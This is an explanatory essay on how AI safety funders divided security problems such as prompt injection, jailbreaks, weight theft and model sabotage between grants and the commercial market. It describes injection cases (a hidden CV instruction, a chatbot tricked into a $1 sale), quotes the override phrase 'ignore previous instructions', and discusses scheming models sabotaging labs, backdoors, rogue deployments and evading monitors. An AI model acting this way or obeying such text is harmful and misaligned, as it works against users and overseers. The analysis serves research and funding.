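# Which AI security problems funders left to the commercial market

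## Why a funder would leave a security problem to companies

Foundations and public programmes that support AI safety research cannot pay for all of it, so they have had to choose which security work to fund. Some declined or gave low priority to work on ordinary software flaws, hidden instructions that turn an AI system against its user, and tricks that get a chatbot to break its rules. Companies lose money to these problems, so they have their own reason to buy protection. Some funders gave priority to problems they judged neglected, such as the theft of AI models by states and sabotage by AI systems inside the companies that build them. Funders have also given other reasons for their choices, and not all of them mentioned the hope that companies would pay. Did this division between funders and companies hold once companies began to buy security for AI systems that act on their own?

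### What "AI security" covers

"AI security" has at least three meanings, and a funder who supports work on one may not fund work on the others.

AI security can mean protecting AI systems from people who try to manipulate them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. Safety concerns failures that nobody wanted, such as bugs and badly specified objectives, while security concerns deliberate attempts to subvert, manipulate or steal from a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a taxonomy of such attacks. According to the OECD's summary, it covers topics from the poisoning of training data to the security of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act on their own.

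AI security can also mean the use of AI for attack or defence. A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers who exploit them and owners who repair them. Another meaning is protecting the laboratories that build the models. Lahav and Nevo mean this in *The AI Security Landscape* when they urge better defences for the most advanced AI against attackers that include states.

Abbey Chaver works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving but wrote *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* in her own name. She sorts the field by adversary instead, separating defence against human attackers, defence against rogue AI, and the response to AI's growing skill at hacking. Her scheme includes a case that fits the usual meanings badly, in which a laboratory's own model is the intruder.

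Five problems recur in the funders' choices. The oldest is application security, which means finding and fixing ordinary flaws in software, including software built around AI models or written by them. One such flaw allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a box on a web page and the database runs it.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system reads, making the system act for the attacker instead of its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve him for interview. A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, as when someone asks for a nerve agent recipe in the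 form of dialogue for a novel. Not all writers distinguish the two terms. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, uses "prompt injection" for a case in which somebody tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for $1.

Companies try to stop both with guardrails, which are filters (usually other models) that check what goes into or comes out of an AI system. How good a guardrail looks depends heavily on the test. One that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will catch every attack on a list built around that phrase, but as David C points out, an attacker has endless ways to reword it. In an adaptive attack, the tester adjusts to the particular defence, as a real attacker would, instead of replaying a fixed list. Guardrails are among the main offerings in the agent security market, where vendors sell companies products and services to protect their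 AI agents.

The other two problems, theft of model weights and sabotage by models, arise inside the companies that develop AI. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A state whose spies copied them could run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's monitoring. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights in five levels and intends the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), to withstand the most capable states. In model sabotage, an AI system harms the organisation that runs it, using access that the organisation gave it or that it has gained. For example, a coding model might leave a back door in its developer's monitoring software.

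### What a grant adds

A problem is neglected when it receives little money and labour relative to its importance. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, chooses causes by their neglectedness, importance and tractability (whether more money would bring progress). Its *Strategic Cause Selection* says that the funder prefers, all else equal, causes that get less attention from "donors, businesses, and governments", because each dollar tends to go further there. An earlier Open Philanthropy text singled out "other major philanthropists". The newer wording explicitly counts commercial spending too, but the rule is a general one for choosing causes and does not mention AI security. It is also weak, because the same text says that a cause can deserve money without being neglected and that the funder has come to give importance much more weight.

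One way to measure how neglected a problem is is to count the people working on it. Chaver estimates that 120 to 150 people work on securing AI-generated code. She estimates that about 120 people, or 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, work on the five problems on her shortlist combined, including protecting weights and detecting rogue AI. She calls her investigation relatively shallow.

Behind the preference lies the idea of counterfactual value: what a grant adds beyond what would have happened without it. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy compares opportunities at the margin, asking what the next dollar would achieve in each place. For a single project the reasoning comes down to

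counterfactual value = V × (1 − p)

where V is the value of the work and p is the chance that somebody else would have paid for it in time.

Two hypothetical projects each cost $2 million and do $10 million worth of good. The first has a 90% chance of commercial funding, so a grant to it adds $10 million × 0.1, or $1 million, which is less than it costs. The second has a 20% chance, so a grant to it adds $8 million, four times its cost. The funder should choose the second, although the two are equally useful. A grant to the first would add as much only if that project did $80 million worth of good, so a project in a crowded field can still merit a grant if the stakes are high enough.

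A funder can only estimate p. Suppose the funder is ten points too optimistic about the market in both cases. The grant to the second project is then worth $9 million instead of $8 million, so the funder should still make it. But if the true chance for the first project is 80%, its grant is worth $2 million and breaks even, so a modest error removes the reason not to fund it. Timing also matters. If companies are sure to pay, but five years late, a grant gets the work done five years sooner, and the value of that depends on what happens in those years.

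*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* also suggests that where others put their money may reflect something they know about a problem's importance or tractability, which a funder who looks only at neglectedness will miss. Companies may avoid a security problem because the benefit would go to other people, or because they have looked at it and see no way to solve it. Only the first is a good reason for a philanthropist to step in. Chaver herself lists intractability among the reasonable arguments against the work she recommends.

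### Why a company may decline a worthwhile measure

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides and pays. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare insecure computers to air pollution because the people who connect them to the internet do not bear all the consequences. They cite the economist Hal Varian's point that a consumer might well spend $20 on antivirus software to protect his own hard disk. Around 2000, though, a typical virus used his machine to attack a large company's website, and he had much less reason to spend $20 to prevent that.

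AI developers can also avoid the harm caused by their own security failures. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* describes a hack that the public never learns about, which may harm the company's users and national security without directly hurting the company's finances or reputation. A company that sharply tightens security on its own also slows its research and product releases.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a measure costs $500 million and cuts the chance of a breach by 2 percentage points. A breach would cost the company $5 billion and society as a whole $200 billion. The company's expected gain is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it makes a sound financial decision when it declines. Society's expected gain is 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion, which is eight times the price. The company would buy the measure only if its own loss from a breach were more than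 $25 billion, or if the price fell below $100 million.

Few philanthropists could pay for an expensive security measure themselves, but they can fund research that lowers its price. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $351 million for 2025, and an expected total of more than $1 billion for 2026, across technical AI safety, security and the training of new people. Even at the higher figure, the hypothetical $500 million measure would use up to half of the year's budget to protect one company. If research reduced the price to $90 million, the company would be willing to buy the measure itself. Brundage also looks to collective investment in research to reduce costs. Chaver describes a similar route, in which policy researchers define a goal, engineers develop something usable, and sales, standards or regulation spread it.

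A funder who looks for externalities will usually choose the same problems as one who looks for counterfactual value. When outsiders bear most of the loss, companies have little reason to pay for the work and are unlikely to do it without a grant, so a grant adds a lot.

### How the reasoning can go wrong

Commercial funding is sometimes a poor substitute for a grant, even when there is plenty of it. The reasoning above assumes that one can replace the other.

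Buyers may be unable to tell good security from bad. Anderson and Moore use the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market, where 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 "lemons" worth $1,000 each are for sale and only the sellers know which is which. No owner of a good car will sell at the average price of $1,500, so the price falls towards $1,000 and only lemons remain. They argue that software buyers cannot measure security either, so buyers will not pay extra for it and vendors have little incentive to supply it. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes this model, arguing that sellers are just as ignorant as buyers, and describes a market for "silver bullets". It cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their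 incidents varied widely. The survey does not settle whether sellers know more than buyers. On either account, heavy spending is weak evidence of protection. David C warns buyers against any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

A product may also protect only the people who pay for it. Anderson and Moore describe two firms, iDefense and Tipping Point, that bought reports of previously unknown software flaws and sent them to the software's maker and their own subscribers at the same time. Subscribers could adjust their firewalls before anyone else. The firms stood to gain if word of a flaw leaked and attackers hit non-subscribers, because a subscription would then look more valuable.

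The market may also fix a problem late. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases. The safer defaults that have made the attack rare came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. Anderson and Moore give two reasons for such delays. A vendor building a platform neglects security at first because it needs to attract customers and the makers of add-on products, and security makes things harder for those makers. Some protections are also worth little until many others have adopted them, so everyone waits. The secure protocols that did spread, such as SSH, benefited each firm immediately, even before others adopted them. Companies can survive ten years of leaked customer records, but if a stolen model reaches a hostile state, fixes prompted by the theft may come too late.

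Finally, a solution may work but stay proprietary. Chaver distinguishes non-profit research groups, which produce technology for public access, from startups that develop security technology to sell, and she welcomes both. Some public goods have hardly any market. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) notes that there is often little commercial incentive to produce reliable public data about advanced models, which is why Coefficient Giving supports the research group Epoch AI. Projects can also move from non-profit to commercial funding. Coefficient Giving backed Theorem, which develops ways to prove mathematically that AI-written code is correct, as a research non-profit that has since become a startup with commercial backing. The grant looks like a success, since private money took over work that philanthropy had started, but access to the results now depends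 more on what the company decides to publish or sell.

### The test for each problem

A funder's decision to leave a security problem to companies was sound only if buyers paid for a solution, the solution worked, and it covered the version of the problem that could cause a catastrophe.

The last of these is easy to overlook, because many people can be working on a problem while almost no one works on its most dangerous part. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that funders should look at how neglected a particular solution is, and disputes the approach of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which counts the people and dollars devoted to a problem as a whole. For example, a shop that buys a guardrail for its chatbot wants to stop customers from talking it into discounts it shouldn't give. The guardrail may do that well and be of no use against a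 patient expert who wants help with a biological weapon, and the shop would have no reason to complain. Chaver sees a similar gap between the laboratory security that the market currently demands and SL5.

Funders judged weight theft and model sabotage to be neglected, so the test for these problems is reversed, and the first question is whether companies did leave them unfunded. If companies paid after all, some grants may have funded work that would have happened anyway. One such case would not prove the funder wrong, since a project with a 20% chance of commercial funding will sometimes get it. Where companies did pay, it also matters whether what they bought worked and whether it was enough to protect against the worst attackers. A developer may spend heavily on defence against ordinary criminals and still neglect defence against states or its own models.

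## What the funding documents include and exclude

In 2025 and 2026, several funders of AI safety research published documents that ranked security problems or ruled some of them out. The documents range from a $40 million call for technical research to a blog post by a single grantmaker. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research on interacting AI agents, cites commercial funding most explicitly, as a reason to exclude product development. The same list of exclusions includes prompt injection and jailbreaks under a separate item. Open Philanthropy and Chaver had other reasons for their priorities.

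### Which jailbreak research Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, and more if enough good applications came in. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and applications closed on 15 April 2025. The call listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as having a high bar for funding. The list did not include protecting model weights from theft. However, Open Philanthropy cautioned that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and did not rank research by importance, so the omission is weak evidence of what the funder thought about the problem.

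The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), explains why jailbreak research had a star. Open Philanthropy thought successful jailbreaks show how well today's methods instil rules and values in models. It expected the ability to instil them to matter more as AI agents became more capable and more common. This argument does not include the losses of companies that deploy chatbots.

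To be eligible, applicants had to propose looking for inputs that make a model competently pursue an undesirable goal. Open Philanthropy meant that the model's actions serve some goal at several points in time or across variations in the situation. For example, an input might lead an agent with access to a company's files to send them to an outside address, and to try another route when its first attempt fails. If the agent instead deleted the wrong folder because it misread a request, the failure would be incompetent. Most jailbreak research uses a less demanding standard, because the tester usually only has to get the model to comply with a request instead of refusing it, or to answer a single question correctly.

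Open Philanthropy drew this distinction because it expected incompetent failures to disappear as developers made their models more capable. Commercial competition may well drive that improvement, but Open Philanthropy based its argument on capability and did not mention who would pay. The argument also gives no reason to expect prompt injection to fade. When a prompt injection gets an agent to carry out the attacker's plan, the agent acts purposefully and may do so well, so the violation is competent. Open Philanthropy compared its criterion with a measure from prompt-injection research that counts how often the agent executes the attacker's malicious actions and excludes cases where it merely loses track of its task.

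Open Philanthropy also listed preferences that favoured work outside commercial security, though these did not decide eligibility. It cared more about inputs that accidentally trigger misbehaviour than about inputs that instruct a model to do harm. It described this as caring more about safety than security, using "security" to mean whether an adversary can make a model violate its developer's specifications.

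Open Philanthropy also preferred research on rules trained into a model over research on rules written in its prompt. For example, a developer can train a model never to help with nerve agents, while a bank that uses the model might write in its prompt that the model must not reveal account balances. Open Philanthropy wanted evidence about how well developers instil a behaviour when they are really trying, and noted that work on prompt injection typically studies rules in the prompt. A proposal on prompt injection could still have qualified if it dealt with competent violations, but this preference would have counted against it.

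The example projects fit these preferences. One was to search the records of real agents at work for unprovoked, goal-directed misbehaviour. Researchers would first have to find a large enough set of records. Another was to build harder and more realistic tasks like those in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Open Philanthropy had heard that models are easier to jailbreak when a task looks artificial, for instance when it features somebody called John Doe. If so, attackers' success rates on existing tests may be higher than they would be on realistic tasks.

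Another starred area sought alternatives to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks that have fooled it. Open Philanthropy accepted only methods that improve the worst behaviour of a single model. This excluded filters and monitors around the model, including the guardrails that companies buy to stop jailbreaks. The reason for the exclusion did not depend on whether guardrails were sold commercially. Open Philanthropy saw some value in monitors, but they have defects of their own, and it thought relying on them heavily was risky because human attackers, or the models themselves, might find ways to evade them.

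Open Philanthropy hoped to fund some work on monitors as part of control evaluations, another starred area. In a control evaluation, one team plays an AI system that is secretly trying to sabotage its developers, while the other tries to get useful work from the system and catch or prevent the sabotage. The funder acknowledged that this research overlaps with defences against prompt injection, but it was most interested in misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody gave it. It preferred settings where the defenders cannot win just by taking the standard application security precautions of OWASP, which publishes guides to common software flaws, and have to rely on oversight by people or other AI systems.

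When Open Philanthropy wanted research on attackers, it often assumed very powerful ones. One starred area was backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger. Researchers had to assume an attacker with full control of the weights. Studies in which the attacker could only manipulate the human ratings used in training had lower priority or were out of scope. Another area was unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge, for example of virology, from a model. Methods had to keep that knowledge from an adversary who has the weights, and Open Philanthropy judged that existing methods fail completely at this. A developer whose model has leaked faces such an adversary, but a shop with a chatbot on its website does not, because its customers can only type.

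### Chaver's shortlist and head counts

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Klemin 2025, *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*). Chaver, a grantmaker there, uses the new name in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, which is not an official position. Her post was online by mid-February 2026, but she probably wrote it before 25 January, because she directs applicants to a Coefficient Giving call that closed that day.

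Chaver looked for the kinds of security work that matter for global catastrophic risks and compared their importance with the investment and attention they receive. For each kind, she listed the organisations involved and estimated how many people at each one contributed to relevant projects. She left out work that relies on heavy machine-learning research, such as interpretability and alignment training, so her survey would have excluded most research on training models to resist jailbreaks.

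*Key problems in AI infrastructure*, published on Multiplier, a blog by staff of Coefficient Giving, recommends five problems. A companion post describes the disasters behind them.

- **Confidentiality and integrity of models.** A terrorist group steals a powerful model, removes its safeguards and uses it to make a biological weapon. Or an insider at a laboratory plants a backdoor and triggers it with a password once the model runs in critical systems.
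- **Authorisation against misuse.** A developer can check users and filter requests only while it runs the model on its own servers. Once someone has stolen the weights, or the developer has published them, only the model's training stands in the way.
- **Secure verification of computing.** Governments agree to limit AI development, but neither side can check what the other's data centres are doing, so both keep racing.
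- **Protocols for untrusted AI labour.** A scheming model does most of a laboratory's research and sabotages the safety work on its successor.
- **Rogue deployments.** A copy of a model runs without oversight, inside the company or elsewhere, and somebody has to notice and shut it down.

Multiplier does list resistance to jailbreaking as a possible protection for models that are no longer under their developer's control.

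Chaver's estimates of the people at work are as follows.

| Work | Examples | People |
|---|---|---|
| *On the shortlist* | | |
| Confidentiality of models | SL5 protection, security regulation for laboratories | 30–40 |
| Integrity of models | Filtering training data, studying sabotage during development | 30–50 |
| Authorisation against misuse | Identity checks and licences for users, safeguards on chips | 2–10 |
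| Verification of computing | Checks on training and other tasks in data centres | 20–30 |
| Untrusted AI labour | Fine-grained permissions, monitoring inside laboratories | 5–15 |
| Rogue deployments | Watching networks and computing use, response plans | 1–5 |
| *Not on the shortlist* | | |
| Cyber evaluations | Benchmarks of hacking skill, decoys for AI agents | 70–80 |
| AI-generated code | Mathematical proof, automated testing and review | 120–150 |
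| Critical infrastructure | Rewriting its code in a safer programming language | 150–200 |

The ranges for the shortlisted work add up to 88 to 150 people, which is consistent with her total of about 120. Since she puts the full-time equivalent at 40 to 60, the average contributor spends a third to a half of the working week on these problems. She doesn't estimate full-time equivalents for the other rows. If the people who secure AI-generated code do so full time, the ratio of their effort to the effort on the shortlisted work is two to three times the ratio of head counts.

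Chaver's figures may also undercount the people working on the shortlisted problems. For these problems, she counts people who have significantly advanced the field "with regards to existential risk". An engineer who protects a laboratory's servers from ordinary criminals may be left out, even though that work also makes the model weights harder to steal. Chaver says she probably missed independent and non-public research too. That omission matters most for protecting weights, because laboratories and intelligence agencies have good reason to keep their methods secret.

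Chaver does not shortlist every problem that few people work on. She counts only 5 to 10 people working on recognising real-world AI-driven incidents and on systems for reporting them, fewer than work on the confidentiality of models, but she leaves this work off her shortlist. It appears to belong to the response to AI's growing skill at hacking, an area she thinks has more mainstream awareness and money than the rest of the field.

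She describes AI red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), cyber evaluations and the protection of critical infrastructure as important but "relatively well-resourced", so she does not recommend them as a top priority. Much of the support she describes is public. She expected the US government and a resilience fund at OpenAI to put more money into responding to AI's hacking skills. She names the Department of Homeland Security and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among those working on critical infrastructure. Her entry for AI-generated code lists security startups alongside DARPA. Her claim that these areas already have resources therefore doesn't imply that companies will pay for them, and a change in government policy could make it false even if companies kept buying the same things.

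She does predict what other funders will do about defence against rogue AI. She considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone outside the AI safety community will work on these problems, and she thinks the problems are somewhat beyond what policymakers are ready to discuss. This makes p very low in the formula for counterfactual value.

A low p does not ensure that the work gets done. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (EA Forum, 1 December 2025) attributes the gaps in the field, including those in AI information security, mainly to a lack of promising applications. Chaver likewise thinks people are the scarcest resource, above all experienced security engineers from AI laboratories, the largest cloud companies and national security agencies. Companies that want to protect their AI agents will look for some of the same engineers. Commercial demand could therefore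 draw people away from neglected problems even while it frees grant money for those problems.

### What the multi-agent funders left to the market

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the Schmidt Sciences call on 11 June 2026, which offered up to $10 million to researchers worldwide. The partners included the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Google.org supported the fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* is the same call on another website. Schmidt Sciences manages it, and the two versions share their text, so they are evidence of one joint decision rather than two independent ones. Applicants could request either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million for one to two years of work. The deadline was 8 August 2026, with decisions planned for the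 autumn.

The call concerns AI agents that different people or companies own and that deal with one another, as when a traveller's agent negotiates with the agents of several hotels. The funders wanted research in four areas:

- realistic environments in which to test large groups of agents;
- the science of how such groups behave and fail;
- the infrastructure that lets agents identify, trust and make commitments to one another;
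- methods for detecting and stopping dangerous behaviour in a whole population of agents.

The funders expected "market forces" to deal with some of the field's problems and others to "fall through the gaps", which they meant the call to fill. They did not list which problems companies would solve, but their remarks on infrastructure give one indication. They observed that protocols for communication between agents, such as A2A, are spreading fast but tend to put usefulness before security. Each new user makes a protocol more attractive to the next, and an established protocol is hard to replace. This resembles Anderson and Moore's account of why software platforms neglect security at first. The funders therefore asked for research to test and strengthen existing protocols, and considered attempts to replace them less likely to succeed.

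The exclusions are in a separate list, which also appears as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*. One exclusion is commercial product development, because, the funders explained, the money was philanthropic and intended for "work that markets would not otherwise do". They still welcomed open tools, and basic research that might later have commercial uses.

The funders put prompt injection and jailbreaks under another excluded item, "single-agent safety", along with malicious web content and methods for detecting all three. They introduced the list with three possible reasons for leaving a topic out: other channels were already pursuing it, it concerned individual agents, or it fell outside the technical, system-level focus of the call. They did not say which reason applied to each topic, but the name of this item suggests the second. The item also covers the alignment and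 interpretability of individual agents, which are standard subjects of philanthropic AI safety research and would be odd to include in a list of problems that companies would pay to solve.

Together, the remark about markets and the item on single agents support only the conclusion that the funders left prompt injection against a single agent to somebody else, who might be a company, a government or another philanthropist. They do not support the broader conclusion that the funders left prompt injection to companies.

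The funders still wanted some of these problems studied, including attacks that spread from agent to agent and groups of agents that divide a harmful task into pieces so that no single agent's safety filter catches it. A hidden instruction on a web page that takes over one shopping assistant is out of scope, but the spread of the attack is in scope if the assistant passes the instruction on to other companies' agents. Companies have less reason to pay for protection against the spread because much of the damage falls on strangers, so this boundary roughly follows the externality, although the funders did not justify it that way.

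### Catastrophic risk as the condition

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, has a different criterion. Coefficient Giving would consider governance work only if it was likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. Its examples of eligible work included cybersecurity for model weights and technical security standards for AI developers. For first-time recipients, it usually preferred grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It could recommend applications to its main partner, Good Ventures, and to more than 20 other philanthropists.

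Its examples of fundable projects also include AI cybersecurity bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws. Software companies often pay such bounties, so Coefficient Giving did not reject a method merely because businesses use it. By the same rule, whether a prompt injection project qualified would depend on what the injected agent could do. A proposal to stop a shopping assistant from leaking discount codes would fail, while one to protect an agent that operates equipment in a virology laboratory might pass.

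After closing the call, Coefficient Giving said it would move staff time from open applications to finding critical gaps itself. Its published calls are therefore becoming a less complete guide to what it funds.

### Funders that did not exclude these problems

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, treats security as a priority in its own right. Its *Security Technologies for Securing AI Systems* requests technologies to protect frontier AI systems and critical infrastructure, including nuclear and energy systems. Chaver sees infrastructure security as a field that already has people and money, whereas Foresight regards traditional security as reactive, piecemeal and dependent on human effort, and believes it cannot keep pace with attackers who use AI. Both may be right, because a field can be well staffed and still rely on methods that will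 not scale. In that case, a grant for a new method could add a lot, even if another grant for the usual work would add little.

Companies have also donated money for AI security research. The AI Safety Fund got its money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and from philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In June 2025 the institute that managed the fund announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the fund. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the remaining money will go to narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. The companies get no product in return, so their donations are not evidence that a market for the results exists.

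Several public funders also did not exclude the security problems that others left aside. They include the UK AI Security Institute, the European Union's Horizon Europe programme with SecureAI (€21.2 million), and DARPA and the US National Science Foundation with AI Forge. The institute, a government body, offered grants for "systemic AI safety" and bounties for new evaluations, and was one of several other sources of money to which Open Philanthropy's 2025 call referred applicants. Some calls concentrate on a single problem, such as cybersecurity (ARIA) or hardware (Longview).

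With this much public money available, a philanthropist who declines to fund work on prompt injection may expect governments or other foundations to pay for it, rather than companies. The probability p that somebody else will pay includes all of these sources, so a funder can estimate p correctly even if it misjudges how much companies will fund.

### The reasons compared

The funding documents are less clear-cut than the idea drawn from them, that AI safety funders left application security, prompt injection and jailbreaks to companies. Open Philanthropy made jailbreaks a favourite topic. The multi-agent funders excluded prompt injection because of how they had designed their programme. Chaver's argument was based on the number of people already doing the work, many of them in government programmes. The table gives each decision and its stated reason.

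| Funder or author | Problem | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Jailbreaks that produce competent, goal-directed violations | Favourite topic | They show how well training instils rules |
| Open Philanthropy | Incompetent failures | Not eligible as jailbreak research | Will fade with capability |
| Open Philanthropy | Breaches of rules given in a prompt, the usual subject of prompt-injection research | Lower preference | Trained rules reveal more about developers' methods |
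| Open Philanthropy | Filters and monitors around a model | Outside the area on alternatives to adversarial training; some funding through control evaluations | Attackers or models may evade them |
| Chaver, in her own name | AI red-teaming, cyber evaluations, critical infrastructure | Not a top priority | Already resourced |
| Chaver, in her own name | Five problems of AI infrastructure | Recommended | Important and neglected |
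| Schmidt Sciences and partners | Prompt injection and jailbreaks of single agents | Out of scope | Concerns individual agents, or handled elsewhere |
| Schmidt Sciences and partners | Commercial product development | Out of scope | Companies will pay |
| Coefficient Giving, governance call | Cybersecurity for model weights | Eligible | Could reduce catastrophic risk |
| Coefficient Giving, governance call | Work without major relevance to catastrophic risk | Not eligible | Outside the purpose of the call |
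| Foresight Institute | Frontier AI systems and critical infrastructure | Included | Traditional security cannot keep pace |

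## Application security and code written by AI

Application security looked like the safest of the five problems to leave to companies. A shop whose website leaks card numbers pays for the investigation and loses customers, so it has a reason to look for flaws before attackers find them. It can test a fix by repeating the attack. Firms already sold scanners, testing and code review, and Chaver counted at least as many people working on AI-generated code as on her whole shortlist.

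AI has since increased both the amount of new code and the number of known flaws. Coding agents write much of the code that companies now ship, as *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) notes, and models find flaws faster than people do. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, describes a short script that prompts a model to read each file of a program, find something exploitable and check that the attack works. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026). A few months later, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version with a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

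### What companies bought

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too useful to attackers to release publicly. In April 2026 it gave early access to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which covered much of the cost of using the model, but the partners still had to use their own engineers to make repairs.

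After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical severity. The security firm Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of software patches.

Companies outside the programme also bought help. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, and customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the scans to a stronger model and billed them as ordinary usage. Anthropic also lets vetted security teams use its models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI offers similar access, and its *Daybreak* invites security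 firms to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

All these figures come from the sellers. They measure repairs, not prevented break-ins, and they don't add up to a total for the market. But they show that companies will pay to find flaws in their own code and will act on the results.

OpenAI also set up a $1 million grant programme for defensive cybersecurity, whose suggested projects included finding flaws in source code and patching them automatically. It awarded money or credits in increments of $10,000, so the original fund could cover at most 100 grants. The *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* mentions thousands of applications in earlier rounds. Many people evidently wanted to do this work and had not found anyone else to pay for all of it.

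### How secure AI-written code is

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three programming tasks, which were to fill in a function, write a file and build a whole project. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether it was secure. Six leading coding agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. But the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1% of the tasks, or at most about a third of its working solutions.

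The researchers built the tasks around places where real software had already gone wrong, so these results don't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. Customers who asked for secure code, or scanned it afterwards, might also have got better results, but many will do neither.

Other measurements give lower rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reviews a study by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, with no improvement in newer and larger models. It also reviews work by Schreiber and Tippe, who found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI. That figure probably understates the rate in raw model output, because scanners miss flaws they do not recognise and developers may have corrected or discarded the worst code before publishing it.

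There is good evidence that AI-written code often contains flaws, but much weaker evidence that it is generally less secure than code written by people. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that benchmark studies typically have no human-written code for comparison, and that direct comparisons have been narrow. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched likely AI-written code with human code from real projects and found security differences that depended on the programming language.

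More code means more flaws to find, even if the rate of flaws stays the same. Buyers may also fail to notice them. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research by Ji and colleagues in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary. Anderson and Moore's comparison with the used-car market applies here too.

### Software that everyone uses and few pay for

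Companies have less reason to repair open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. OpenAI cites an estimate that open-source software makes up 70% to 90% of modern software. Its maintainers, who review changes and release new versions, are often volunteers. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey of 23 critical projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. One man maintains the main time-zone file for Linux systems without pay. The original maintainer of libxml2, which many programs use to read structured data, stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little income.

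PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, also depends on a few volunteers, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026). In October 2026, many sites went down during an emergency over a flaw in PHP. OpenAI researchers had discovered the flaw, according to *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* (Higgins).

A calculation by IBM and Red Hat illustrates why users of such software pay so little towards it. The companies imagined a flaw in JAXB, a tool that Java programs use to exchange data, and estimated that 285,000 applications might contain it. Dealing with the flaw separately in each application would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or $2,500 per application, according to Kumari in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*.

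If a $50,000 review of JAXB had one chance in 10,000 of catching the flaw before release, it would save users a total of $71,250 on average, more than its price, but would save the owner of one application only 25 cents. Each owner would prefer that somebody else paid. A bank with 1,000 affected applications would have $2.5 million at stake and would save $250 on average, so large users have more reason to contribute, but not enough to pay for this review alone.

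AI has made the shortage of maintainers worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed time to write patches. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

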